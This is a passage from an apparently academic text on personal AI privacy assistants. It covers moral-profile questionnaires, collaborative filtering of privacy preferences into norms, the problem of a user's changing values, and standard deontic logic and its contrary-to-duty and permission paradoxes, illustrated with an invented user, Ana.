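Earlier studies had found that honest and humble people tend to score high on idealism and low on relativism, and that Machiavellian people tend to show the reverse. Alfieri and colleagues used a clustering program to group students with similar scores, then compared the groups. They did not report correlations between their scales. They called one group of 210 students "virtuous" and another of 107 "opportunist". The table gives each group's average, in standard deviations above or below the mean. The last column, calculated from their reported test statistics, shows how much of the variation between students the grouping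 accounts for.

| | Virtuous | Opportunist | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealism | 0.29 | −0.33 | 12% |
| Relativism | −0.19 | 0.33 | 6% |
| Honesty/humility | 0.50 | −0.98 | 49% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.35 | 6% |
| Machiavellianism | −0.45 | 0.63 | 36% |
| Narcissism | −0.49 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Normativism | −0.06 | 0.12 | under 1% |
| *Privacy violations* | −0.20 | 0.39 | 8% |
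| *Copyright infringement* | −0.21 | 0.41 | 9% |
| *Caution* | 0.10 | −0.20 | 2% |

The groups differ mainly in honesty, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and much less in the two scales that measure moral outlook. The profile is therefore closer to a personality type than to a description of someone's ethics. It is also only weakly related to behaviour. A student's group explains 8% of the variation in privacy violations and 2% of the variation in caution, the behaviour a privacy assistant most needs to predict. The students reported their behaviour in the same questionnaire as their personality, so even these figures are weak evidence that the profile predicts behaviour.

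Alfieri and colleagues also tried four groups, which they called legalist, sensible, virtuous and opportunist. This did not help much, because opportunists again reported the most privacy violations and the other three groups did not differ from one another.

A year later, the Exosoul team said its main reason for starting again was that these profiles predicted behaviour poorly. It concluded that calling someone idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine what that person would do in a particular case. It had also come to see the labels as judgemental.

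### Thirteen scenarios and a moral oracle

The new questionnaire presents 13 short scenarios and asks what the person would do. In one, the machine that hands out queue numbers at a post office breaks down just as the person is leaving, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. The person answers yes or no to whether they would stop and help, then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four things influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences, and respect for the law.

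In a first trial, 88 of 122 participants finished, taking 26 minutes on average. The researchers had written some scenarios to bring out one of the four reasons, and they report that this worked, but their figures are less clear. In one scenario, participants decide whether to tell an acquaintance about a lie that damages her reputation. The researchers take consequences for oneself as the main reason for not telling her, but the 14 people who made that choice rated those consequences at 4.36 on average and personal experience at 4.43. The researchers acknowledge that personal experience scored high almost everywhere, so it barely distinguishes one person from another. They plan to replace it with two questions, one about satisfaction with one's choice and one about how the choice looks to others. The trial did not compare anyone's answers with their conduct, so we don't know whether the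 new questionnaire predicts conduct better than the old one.

Donati and colleagues then proposed treating the answers as evidence of dispositions. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in hot tea even if nobody ever puts it in tea. In the usual analysis, a disposition links a stimulus (the tea) to a manifestation (dissolving) through a conditional, such as "if the cube were in hot tea, it would dissolve." Similarly, a helpful person would help if someone needed it. Dispositions suit soft ethics because they tie each tendency to a context and allow for degrees, so one person can be more helpful than another.

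In their model, a scenario is the stimulus and the person's answer is the manifestation. The four reasons become scales, with altruism at the top of the first and obedience to the law at the top of the last. Each scenario tests one or more of the four, which gives 16 possible categories if "none" is included. The software would apply what it learns from one scenario to every other scenario in the same category.

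Before it infers anything, the software has to check whether a person's answer fits her reasons. Donati and colleagues use a function for this, called a "moral oracle", which takes the scenario, the answer and the ratings and returns true or false. In the post office scenario, the oracle returns true if someone helps the clerk and rates the consequences for others at 4, or walks away and rates them at 1. If someone helps with a rating of 1, or walks away with a rating of 4, it returns false and the software infers nothing.

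Nobody has built this oracle. Donati and colleagues assume that it exists and leave its construction to later work, because building it would require specifying the morally positive answer to each scenario. That is hard to do in a project meant to avoid judging its users. For example, someone might walk past the clerk because she thinks a second person handing out numbers would cause confusion. She would sincerely rate the consequences for others at 4, and the oracle would discard her answer because the designers had a different idea of helping.

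The categories also remove much of the context that made dispositions attractive. If Ana stops to help the clerk, her assistant could treat this as a reason to share her medical records with a research team, since both cases depend on the consequences for others.

In another scenario, the gate to a private park is open, nobody is around, and the trees are full of ripe fruit. If someone would steal some and gives the law a low rating, the software infers a "law defying" disposition. But Exosoul's rule about hard ethics prevents the exoskeleton from acting on that disposition.

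### Filling the gaps from similar people

Thirteen scenarios cover few of the requests that Ana's assistant will face, and she won't answer hundreds of questions. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue that asking constantly doesn't work anyway, because people click whatever makes the question go away. They propose collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's missing preferences from the answers of similar people, as online shops do when they recommend products. They want the results expressed as norms, which are short and easy for people to understand. Software can check norms for contradictions, and other devices can plan around them. For example, if Ana forbids sharing at night, a service can wait until morning to send its request.

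Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. Record each known preference as a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval).
2. For each pair of users, add up the differences between their answers to the questions both have answered. This is their separation.
3. To fill a gap for one user, find the people closest to her who have answered the missing question.
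4. Take the average of their answers as her predicted preference.
5. Turn the prediction into a norm, for example a prohibition at −0.25 or below and a permission at 0.25 or above. Anything in between produces no norm.

Suppose Ana's assistant does not know whether her insurer may have her pulse readings, and three other users, also invented, have answered that question.

| | Free hours to colleagues | Medication list to gym | Pulse readings to insurer | Separation from Ana |
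|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | unknown | |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| David | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the assistant uses the two closest people, Ben and Carla, the average is −0.75 and it adopts a prohibition.

Serramia and colleagues also describe thresholds that depend on confidence, which is higher when the similar users are close to the person and agree with each other. In their example formula, a prediction of 0.33 is enough for a permission at full confidence, but a prohibition needs −0.67. At every confidence level above zero, the formula makes it easier to permit sharing than to forbid it, which is a strange default for a privacy assistant. They do suggest making prohibitions easier in sensitive contexts.

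The researchers tested the predictions on a survey of 1,737 people about smart speakers and similar assistants. Each person answered about 170 of the survey's 825 questions, rating whether a particular data flow was acceptable on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers hid about 35 answers from each of 347 people and predicted them from the answers of the other 1,390 participants, using about 71 known answers per person to measure similarity. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and real answers, in points on the five-point scale.

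| Method | All test participants | The 100 people with the most varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people's answers | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average of everyone's answers | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Random guess | 1.61 | 1.88 |

Similar people are clearly a better guide than the whole population, even for those whose answers vary most. In the next test, another 47 people answered 32 questions each and then rated how appropriate they found three predicted norms and three random ones. The predicted norms did better, but they closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' ratings and a perfect score. Serramia and colleagues point out that even norms matching a person's real preferences would probably not get a perfect score, because people read extra context into them. On the other hand, the test left out cases in which the prediction was too unclear to produce a norm.

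A strong preference can also be translated into more than one kind of norm. If the user strongly approves of an action, the original proposal obliges the agent to perform it, while the later procedure only permits the agent to do so. Permission is safer, because Ana can like an action without requiring the agent to perform it.

It is also unclear who is the normative authority for a predicted norm. Ana did not make the rule about her insurer, but it exists because Ben and Carla dislike such sharing.

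Pooling answers creates a privacy risk that neither paper discusses. To find Ana's nearest neighbours, someone has to compare her answers with those of many others. A central database of such answers would reveal what thousands of people most want to hide. Secure multi-party computation, which Zhao and colleagues used for drivers' pay, might allow the comparison without exposing individual answers. A simpler remedy would be for Ana's assistant to download the answers of consenting volunteers and look for similar people on her own device. The published experiment already drew its predictions from a fixed pool of this kind. But such a pool would contain no answers about services that appear after the survey, so volunteers would have to keep answering new questions.

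### Stated, shown and aspired-to values

The questionnaires record what people say they would do or find acceptable. An assistant could also learn Ana's values from what she does or from the person she wants to become, and these sources can give different results. She may say that privacy matters to her but accept every cookie banner, and wish she read them.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's stated privacy concerns were a useful guide to their choices about travel data but not about financial data. The study had about 200 people in the United States train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share in 20 situations. Participants also named the areas of life in which privacy concerned them. Those who named travel let the assistant always share their travel data in 20% of cases, compared with 36% for all participants. For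 finance, the figure was 22% both for those who named it and for all participants.

People's conduct is also an imperfect measure of their values. All but 3% of the participants shared data that the task did not need at least once. When participants wrongly believed that an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Those choices reflected a mistake about the task more than a low regard for privacy. An assistant that learned from them would store the mistake as a preference and, with collaborative filtering, apply it to similar users.

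People were also most consistent on the tasks with the lowest stakes. About 85% either allowed all data or refused all data for entertainment or smart-home tasks, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. An assistant can thus learn which data Ana would allow for films from a few choices, but it will need many more to learn what she would allow for banking.

An assistant needs a separate model of its user's aspirations. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personalised AI advisor that uses questionnaires, interviews and digital traces to build two models of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to be. In his example, the user is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to vegetarianism, and a host offers her a meat dish. The advisor compares the two models and gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to who she wants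 to be, whereas an assistant that copied her recent meals would tell her to eat the dish.

### The Anchoring Problem

The guest might reply that she does not recognise herself in this vegetarian. An assistant then has to choose between preserving the values its user started with ("dropping anchor") and adjusting to whatever she now says she values or aspires to ("chasing the horizon"). Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

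Ana told her assistant in January never to give her health data to an insurer. In June her insurer offers a discount for her pulse readings, and she tells the assistant to send them. When it reminds her of the rule, she says she no longer feels that way. Lang distinguishes three possible explanations. The assistant may have misunderstood her in January, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the old value and be giving in to temptation. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change in values, but a person giving in to temptation can sincerely say either.

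If the assistant keeps to the January rule, it protects Ana from the insurer's discount and from her own weak moments, but it also holds her to a rule she no longer agrees with if she has really changed her mind. The 2022 Exosoul study leaned toward keeping to earlier values when it described its profiles as fairly stable because personality traits rarely change over the years. But keeping to a profile helps only if the profile is accurate, and those profiles predicted little. If the rule was borrowed from similar people, the assistant could end up defending a value that Ana never had.

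Following what the user said most recently respects her authority over her own life. But it lets anyone who can briefly influence her rewrite her values, and platforms are practised at such influence. The assistant may also influence her. Lang notes that people tend to trust machines too much, even about what they themselves believe. A user might accept a false description of herself because it comes from her assistant, and then gradually come to fit it.

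Serramia, Criado and Luck suggest repeating the prediction from time to time and, if the result has changed, updating the norm or asking the user. This would catch some changes that Ana forgot to mention. But the prediction also depends on other people's answers, so if Ben and Carla come to like insurers, the prediction for Ana changes even though she has not changed.

Aiming for the person the user wants to be is not enough either. Lang points out that people's aspirations can be vague, unrealistic or contradictory, and that they change.

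His own solution is "co-reasoning", in which the assistant and its user discuss the apparent change and both give reasons. The assistant might ask what Ana thought when she made the rule, whether something has happened since, and why the discount matters now. A large, sudden and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one. Ana has to explain why the assistant should believe that her values have changed, but she doesn't have to defend the new values. If the conversation doesn't settle the question, the assistant keeps its existing representation of her values.

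Lang takes his account of temptation from the philosopher Agnes Callard. On her view, a person who acts against her better judgement has two ways of valuing that she cannot keep in view at the same time. She endorses the dominant one on reflection, but the subordinate one still moves her. Lang would have the assistant side with the dominant one by default, while allowing that the subordinate one may be a new value forming. If the person feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests temptation, whereas feeling estranged from the old value suggests real change.

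These signs can mislead. Lang cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he believes that helping him is wrong. An assistant that treated the guilt as a sign of weakness would have urged Huck to turn Jim in. Lang accepts that such feelings are only defeasible evidence, which later facts can outweigh. His argument is philosophical, and he does not report testing whether software can tell temptation from a change of heart.

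Co-reasoning also suits an advisor better than an agent. Lang says his system holds its user to account without vetoing her choices. That is true for the dinner guest, who can eat the meat whatever the system advises. But Ana's assistant controls her data, so it vetoes her choice if it waits for a better reason before acting on her new value.

The assistant could get around this by treating Ana's instruction as an exception to her January rule. It could ask her once whether she is sure, send the June readings if she confirms, and keep the rule for future requests until they have talked about it. Ana would still make the decision, but accepting one tempting offer wouldn't change the rule. GAAP already allows permission for a single occasion.

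How much the assistant should question Ana before acting would then depend on whether it can undo the action. It can send the insurer withheld readings next week, but it cannot take back readings it has already sent. In a medical emergency, though, withholding information may be the harder choice to undo. If Ana says in a moment of irritation that nobody may ever see her medication list, and the assistant drops rule 4 without questioning her, an ambulance crew may have to treat her without the list.

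## Standard deontic logic and what goes wrong with it

Once Ana has chosen her rules, her assistant still has to work out what they require in a particular case. If it must not pass on her medication list without her consent, it should conclude that it must not pass the list to her insurer without her consent, even though no rule mentions insurers. It can use standard deontic logic (SDL) to draw such conclusions. SDL handles Ana's first and fifth rules well but fails on her second, the duty to report a leak.

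### The language and the axioms

SDL adds the symbol O to ordinary propositional logic, which builds sentences with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or, meaning at least one of the two) and → (if ... then). The arrow means less than "if" does in English, because p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. A false p is therefore enough to make it true. Putting O in front of any formula gives another formula. As before, Pp is short for ¬O¬p and Fp for O¬p.

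The axioms are:

- **Tautologies:** every formula that is true whatever its letters stand for, such as p ∨ ¬p.
- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If p → q ought to hold and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its opposite is not. By the definition of P, whatever is obligatory is therefore permitted.

Standard deontic logic has two rules for deriving new formulas. Modus ponens allows the step from p and p → q to q. Necessitation allows the step from p to Op, but only if p is a theorem, meaning that it follows from the axioms alone. If the assistant has leaked Ana's list, the statement that it did so is true but not a theorem, so necessitation does not make the leak a duty.

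Necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, so in SDL it ought to be the case that Ana either has or has not joined a gym. McNamara and Prakken report in *Introduction*, an overview of the field, that von Wright left the rule out of his 1951 system for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians accept the rule as a convenience, because it makes SDL one of a well-studied family of modal logics.

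A short proof gives another useful rule, called RM: if p → q is a theorem, then so is Op → Oq.

1. p → q is a theorem (assumption).
2. O(p → q) is a theorem (necessitation).
3. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) (axiom K).
4. Op → Oq (modus ponens, from 2 and 3).

Because of RM, Ana does not need to mention insurers. Let d again stand for "the assistant passes on Ana's medication list without her consent", and let i stand for "the list goes to her insurer". If d is false, then d ∧ i is false, so ¬d → ¬(d ∧ i) is a tautology. RM then gives O¬d → O¬(d ∧ i). Rule 1 is O¬d, so the assistant must not pass the list to her insurer without her consent. Without RM or something like it, Ana would have to name every possible recipient.

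### Ideal worlds

The formulas get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world w has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything goes as the norms of w require. Logicians write wRv when v is an ideal world of w. Op is true at w if p is true at every ideal world of w, Pp if p is true at one or more of them, and Fp if p is true at none.

The relation R has to be serial, which means that every world has at least one ideal world. If a world w had none, no proposition could fail in an ideal world of w, so everything would be obligatory at w and nothing would be permitted. Seriality corresponds to axiom D. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes a course in which students test such correspondences in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

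A world need not be ideal from its own standpoint, so Op can be true where p is false. Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the first attempt at a deontic logic, ruled this out because its axioms unintentionally implied that something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case.

Rules 1 and 5 are easy to express in standard deontic logic. Rule 1 is O¬d, and rule 5 is Ps, where s means "the assistant shows colleagues when Ana is free". Here is a small model with one actual world and two ideal ones.

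| World | Leaks the list (d) | Shows free hours (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | yes | no |
| Ideal 1 | no | yes |
| Ideal 2 | no | no |

O¬d is true at the actual world because neither ideal world contains a leak. The assistant has broken this rule, because d is also true there. Ps is true because s is true in the first ideal world, and P¬s is true because s is false in the second, so the assistant may show the hours or keep them to itself.

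The theorems of SDL are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model. A single model in which the rules are true and the conclusion is false is therefore enough to show that the conclusion does not follow from the rules. The table gives such a model for Os, since both rules are true in it and Os is false. Isabelle's companion program Nitpick searches for such models automatically.

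### The duty to report a leak

Roderick Chisholm described the best-known problem for SDL in 1963. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

Ana's first three rules have the same structure. Let t stand for "the assistant tells Ana, on the same day, that it has passed on the list", and suppose the assistant has just sent the list to her gym without asking.

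1. O¬d. The assistant must not pass on the list without consent (Ana's rule 1).
2. O(¬d → ¬t). It ought to be that if the assistant has not passed on the list, it sends no notice (Ana's rule 3).
3. d → Ot. If it has passed on the list, it must tell her (Ana's rule 2).
4. d. It has passed on the list.

In English, these statements fit together without difficulty. In SDL, they lead to a contradiction:

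- By K, statement 2 gives O¬d → O¬t. With statement 1, this gives O¬t, so the assistant must not send the notice.
- By modus ponens, statements 3 and 4 give Ot, so it must send the notice.
- By D, Ot gives ¬O¬t, which contradicts the first result.

McNamara and Prakken call the first step deontic detachment, because it derives a duty from another duty, and the second factual detachment, because it derives a duty from a fact. Each seems reasonable by itself, but SDL uses the same O for both resulting duties, even though deontic detachment derives the duty that belongs to a world where the assistant behaved well and factual detachment derives the duty it has after behaving badly.

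In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program using these formulas could prove that it must send the list to a newspaper. The same problem occurs with real law. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) translated part of the GDPR into SDL. Companies must process personal data lawfully, and they must erase data they have processed unlawfully. A customer's contract also obliges the company to keep her data if it has processed them lawfully. Given the added fact that the company had processed some data unlawfully, automatic theorem provers found the set inconsistent. They also proved the right answer, that the company must erase the data, but they could have proved the opposite from the same formulas. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) returns to the case and reports that a prover found a contradiction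 in a few milliseconds.

The problem may lie in how the rules were translated into logic. The O is outside the conditional in statement 2 and inside it in statement 3. Each rule could take either form, which gives four combinations, and Benzmüller and colleagues report Isabelle's result for each one in the Jones example. The table applies those results to Ana's rules. Its last column shows which duty about the notice follows once the assistant has leaked the list.

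| Ana's rule 3 | Ana's rule 2 | Verdict | Duty after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬t) | d → Ot | Contradiction | To send it and not to send it |
| O(¬d → ¬t) | O(d → t) | Rule 2 follows from rule 1 | Not to send it |
| ¬d → O¬t | d → Ot | Rule 3 follows from the leak | To send it |
| ¬d → O¬t | O(d → t) | Both rules follow from the other statements | None |

In the second row, rule 1 already ensures that no ideal world contains a leak. Since d → t is true wherever d is false, O(d → t) is automatically true, but so is O(d → ¬t). Ana's rule about reporting leaks therefore adds nothing, and rules 1 and 3 together still require the assistant to keep quiet about the leak it has caused.

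In the third row, rule 3 follows from the mere fact of a leak, which it should not. Once d is true, ¬d → O¬t is true whatever comes after the arrow, so "if the assistant has not leaked the list, it must send a notice" would be true as well. The row is still more tempting for a programmer, because under it the assistant must tell Ana if it has leaked the list and must not send a false alarm if it hasn't.

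The third row has a further problem. SDL derives O(¬d ∧ t) from O¬d and Ot, so in every ideal world the assistant keeps the list private and also tells Ana that it has leaked it, which is the false alarm she wrote rule 3 to prevent. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that the original translation has the same flaw.

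Almost all deontic logicians accept that O and the ordinary arrow cannot express a duty like Ana's rule 2, but they disagree about which symbol to replace. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) sets out a partial defence of SDL that keeps O and replaces the arrow with a stronger conditional. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, describe the more common conclusion that such duties need a two-place operator, O(t/d), which means "t ought to be the case, given d".

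### Delete the data, or sell them

Suppose Ana leaves her gym and it must now delete her data. "The gym deletes the data" implies "the gym deletes or sells the data", so by RM the gym has a duty to delete or sell the data. Selling the data then looks like one of two ways to comply. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published this puzzle in 1941, using a duty to post a letter, which entails a duty to post it or burn it.

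Defenders of SDL can reply that the derived duty is harmless while the original one stands. In every ideal world, "deletes or sells" is true only because the gym deletes the data. A gym that sells the data and keeps its copy still breaks the duty to delete. But the derived duty becomes dangerous when separated from the original. If Ana's assistant told the gym's agent only that the gym must "delete or sell", the gym could sell the data and show that it had complied with the message. An assistant should therefore send duties as the authority issued them.

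*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) goes further and argues that there is no paradox. It uses answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules and software looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. To get from posting a letter to burning it, the programmer would have to add a rule that nothing in the real world supports. Leaving out such rules is good advice for writing ASP programs, but in SDL a duty to post the letter still implies a duty to post it or burn it, because "p or q" follows from p alone.

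RM causes trouble with other ordinary rules too. In a puzzle that Arthur Prior published in 1958, someone ought to help a man who has been robbed. In Ana's version, the assistant ought to report a leak that has occurred. If this is written as O(d ∧ t), RM yields Od, a duty to leak. Here the translation is easy to fix by moving d outside the O, as in d ∧ Ot, because the leak is a circumstance and not part of the duty.

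A rule that limits the damage of a wrong is harder to mend. Ana might add, "If you ever do pass on my list without my consent, at least encrypt it." Let c stand for "the assistant passes on the list without consent, in encrypted form". The new rule is d → Oc, which gives Oc after a leak. Since c implies d, RM then gives Od, which contradicts rule 1. James Forrester's original example, from 1984, is a man who ought not to kill his mother but, if he does, ought to kill her gently. McNamara and Prakken note that this defeats some solutions to Chisholm's puzzle. Jones's duty to help and his duty about the message can apply at different times, but the killing and its gentleness happen together, as do the leak and its encryption. One proposed remedy applies O only to the gentleness, or here the encryption, so that the act itself is not part of the duty.

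### "My address or my location"

Ana tells her assistant that it may give a health app her home address or her GPS location. Most people would take this to mean that the assistant can choose which to give. Let a stand for giving the address and l for giving the location. In SDL, P(a ∨ l) is true if at least one ideal world contains either disclosure, and all such worlds might contain only the address. Pl, the permission to give the location, therefore does not follow from Ana's permission.

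Adding the missing principle, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), would make everything permitted if anything is. RM already gives Pp → P(p ∨ q) for any q, and the two formulas together give Pp → Pq. The assistant's permission to show colleagues Ana's free hours would then also let it leak her medication list. No duty would remain, because the opposite of every duty would be permitted too. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls this result "permission explosion" and considers a guarded form of the principle. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes this inference and Ross's among its test questions for language models.

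A defender of SDL can again reply that the translation is wrong, and write Ana's sentence as Pa ∧ Pl. This works, and it doesn't commit Ana to allowing both disclosures at once. Pa and Pl can be true while P(a ∧ l) is false, if one ideal world contains only the first disclosure, another contains only the second, and none contains both. So SDL can express the burglary precaution of Xu and colleagues' agent, in which an app may have the address or the location but not both.

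However, SDL cannot apply that precaution properly. The ban on giving both is O¬(a ∧ l), which is equivalent to O(a → ¬l). Suppose the assistant has already given the app Ana's address. It should now withhold her location, but O¬l does not follow, because the ideal worlds may be ones in which the assistant kept the address private and gave out the location instead. As in the second row of the table for Ana's leak, O is outside the conditional, so the duty cannot be derived from the facts.

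### Two duties that clash

In Ana's medical emergency, rule 4 gives Og, where g is again "the assistant gives the list to the ambulance crew", and rule 1 is still O¬d. While she is unconscious, g implies d even in ideal worlds, so O(g → d) holds. By K, Og and O(g → d) together imply Od, which by D contradicts O¬d.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of conflict between duties. In the first, a person has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to meet him, and neither promise necessarily outweighs the other. In the second, a person has promised to meet someone for lunch but has to rush her choking child to hospital. Everyone agrees that the child comes first, and Ana's emergency is of this second kind. SDL cannot rank the two duties because it does not allow duties to conflict.

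Removing D does not help. For any x, the formula ¬d → (d → x) is a tautology, since d and ¬d cannot both be true. Necessitation and two uses of K turn it into O¬d → (Od → Ox). An assistant with both duties, Od and O¬d, therefore has the duty Ox for every x, including both selling Ana's data and not selling them. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains that an ideal world would have to make the same sentence both true and false, so there are no ideal worlds left. SDL without D still derives both Ot and O¬t in Chisholm's puzzle, so dropping D fails to solve it for the same reason.

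One can defend D by reserving O for final verdicts, made after weighing everything. Considerations often conflict, but on this view a person never has two final duties that she cannot both fulfil. Rule 1 as Ana wrote it would then be a draft that lacks an exception for emergencies, and the contradiction would be a useful warning to whoever writes the rules. But the same warning appears for her rules about reporting a leak, which need no exception. It also comes too late if nobody tests the rules before the ambulance arrives.

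### When the rules are silent

Suppose Ana's gym installs cameras that recognise members by their walk, and the gym's agent asks for a short video of her walking. None of her five rules covers this. In SDL, everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so sending the video must be one of the three, but her rules do not determine which.

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright (1963) argued that permission has two meanings. An act is weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also made it subject to a norm, roughly by considering the act and deciding to allow it. Rule 5 strongly permits showing colleagues Ana's free hours, whereas sending the video is only weakly permitted. SDL writes both as P, so a program that stores only the formulas loses the difference.

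Von Wright had earlier treated permission as the absence of a prohibition, but he gave up this view because nobody can list all possible acts in advance. He pointed out that nobody could get drunk before people had discovered how to distil alcohol. An authority may not have considered the status of a new act. Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputed von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. Either way, an agent's designer has to decide what it should do with a request that its user never thought about.

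One possibility is to permit everything that the rules do not forbid. Von Wright stressed that this is itself a norm, which an authority may or may not adopt, and that adopting it closes the gaps in a set of rules. Xu and colleagues' agent follows this norm by approving any request that no earlier plan covers, so it would send the video.

The opposite default forbids everything that the rules do not permit. If Ana has permitted neither sending the video nor withholding it, this default forbids both, so the assistant will do wrong whatever it does. Von Wright solves this by applying the default only to acts, not to omissions. The assistant may then disclose only what Ana has allowed, which suits privacy much better.

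GAAP, the system that checks each disclosure against its user's stored permissions, leaves the gap open and asks her, which in von Wright's terms means asking the authority for a new norm. Asking is best when Ana can answer, but not when she is unconscious. If the ambulance crew asked for her blood type, which none of her five rules covers, an assistant that forbids all unlisted disclosures would refuse, one that permits them would answer, and one that asks would wait for Ana's reply.

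Strong permissions also differ in what they require of other people. The weakest kind means only that the authority will tolerate the act. Von Wright calls a permission a right if the authority also forbids other people to prevent the act, and a claim if the authority orders them to make it possible. Ana can tolerate her assistant booking a gym, but she cannot give it a right against a platform that blocks third-party agents. Only a law or contract that binds the platform could do that, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want rules against such blocking.

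### Obligatory according to Ana

In the models of SDL, Op is either true or false. The instruction "Do not pass on my medication list" seems to be neither, though the assistant can obey or disobey it. Logic is the study of which sentences must be true if others are, so if norms cannot be true, there seems to be nothing for a logic of norms to study. Yet a ban on leaking the list plainly entails a ban on leaking it to an insurer. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised this dilemma in 1937.

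The usual reply separates a norm from a statement that the norm exists. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" may be giving permission, but a passer-by who says the same words is reporting a regulation, and that report is true or false. According to McNamara and Prakken, Carlos Alchourrón argued in 1969 that only a logic of such reports can be based on truth. Ana creates a norm when she first tells her assistant not to pass on her list. When the assistant later relies on O¬d, it can treat the formula as a report that Ana's rules forbid the disclosure.

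In that case, O should have a subscript for its source, so that O_Ana p means "according to Ana's rules, p is obligatory". Someone can check this against the record of her rules without deciding whether Ana is right. Her rules may require the gym to delete a payment record (p) while tax law requires it to keep the record (¬p). O_Ana p and O_law ¬p can then both be true, because they describe different sets of rules. The assistant still needs a way to choose between them, which the subscripts do not provide.

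D also has a different status under the new reading. Alchourrón and others held that conflicting duties are inconsistent in a logic of norms, but not in a logic of statements about norms, because it should be possible to describe an inconsistent set of rules consistently. If Ana told the assistant in January to withhold her pulse readings and in June to send them, and never withdrew the first instruction, a correct report of her instructions includes both. D would then be a standard that her rules ought to meet but can violate.

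K becomes doubtful too, since Ana may have issued two rules without noticing what follows from them. The assistant can record only what she said, or it can add the consequences. If it adds all of them while her instructions conflict, everything becomes obligatory according to Ana, as in the earlier result. It needs to keep the rules she issued in a separate list and be careful about what it derives from them.

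The description reading fits weak permission well, because ¬O_Ana ¬p is true whenever her rules neither contain nor imply a ban on p. A strong permission needs its own entry in the record, because it describes a decision Ana made.

SDL also doesn't represent who has a duty. Whether Ana renews her gym membership is her own business, so a friend's assistant must not bring it about that she renews, or that she doesn't. If m stands for "Ana renews", the obvious translations of these two duties are O¬m and O¬¬m, which contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common solution that adds an operator B for "the agent brings it about that". The duties become O¬Bm and O¬B¬m, and the assistant can fulfil both by leaving the decision to Ana.

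The subscript also determines how to record the prohibition that Ana's assistant borrowed from Ben and Carla. Ana neither issued that rule nor said anything that implies it, so it does not count as "obligatory according to Ana", even if she would agree with it when asked. The assistant can store it as a prediction about what she would forbid, but it becomes one of her norms only if she confirms it.

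## Rules with exceptions, broken duties and priorities

Ana's assistant has to handle two events on which standard deontic logic fails, a leak of her medication list and an emergency in which an ambulance crew needs the list. Logicians have handled cases like the leak mainly by making duties depend on circumstances, and cases like the emergency mainly by letting one rule override another. The assistant needs both methods, and someone has to tell it which rule takes priority.

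### Ranking the worlds

The dyadic obligation operator O(t/d) takes two arguments and means that t ought to be the case given d. Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, whereas dyadic logic ranks them from better to worse. O(t/d) is true if t holds in all the best worlds among those where d holds. Rule 1 has no condition, so it becomes O(¬d/⊤), where ⊤ is a tautology, which holds in every world.

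This ranking fits Ana's first three rules:

| Rank | Leak (d) | Same-day notice (t) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | Nothing has gone wrong |
| 2 | no | yes | False alarm |
| 3 | yes | yes | Reported leak |
| 4 | yes | no | Concealed leak |

The best world has no leak, so rule 1 is true. Among the worlds with a leak, the best has a notice, so rule 2, O(t/d), is true. Among the worlds without a leak, the best has no notice, so rule 3, O(¬t/¬d), is true. The rules are therefore consistent, even if the assistant has leaked the list. None of them follows from the other two. For example, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes rule 2 false but leaves rules 1 and 3 true.

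The same method handles Ana's rule that any leak should at least be encrypted. The rule becomes O(c/d), which ranks encrypted leaks above unencrypted ones but below keeping the list private. Pigozzi and van der Torre, in the Journal of Applied Logics (2017), quote Bengt Hansson's description of such duties as making "the best out of the sad circumstances".

### From a conditional duty to an actual one

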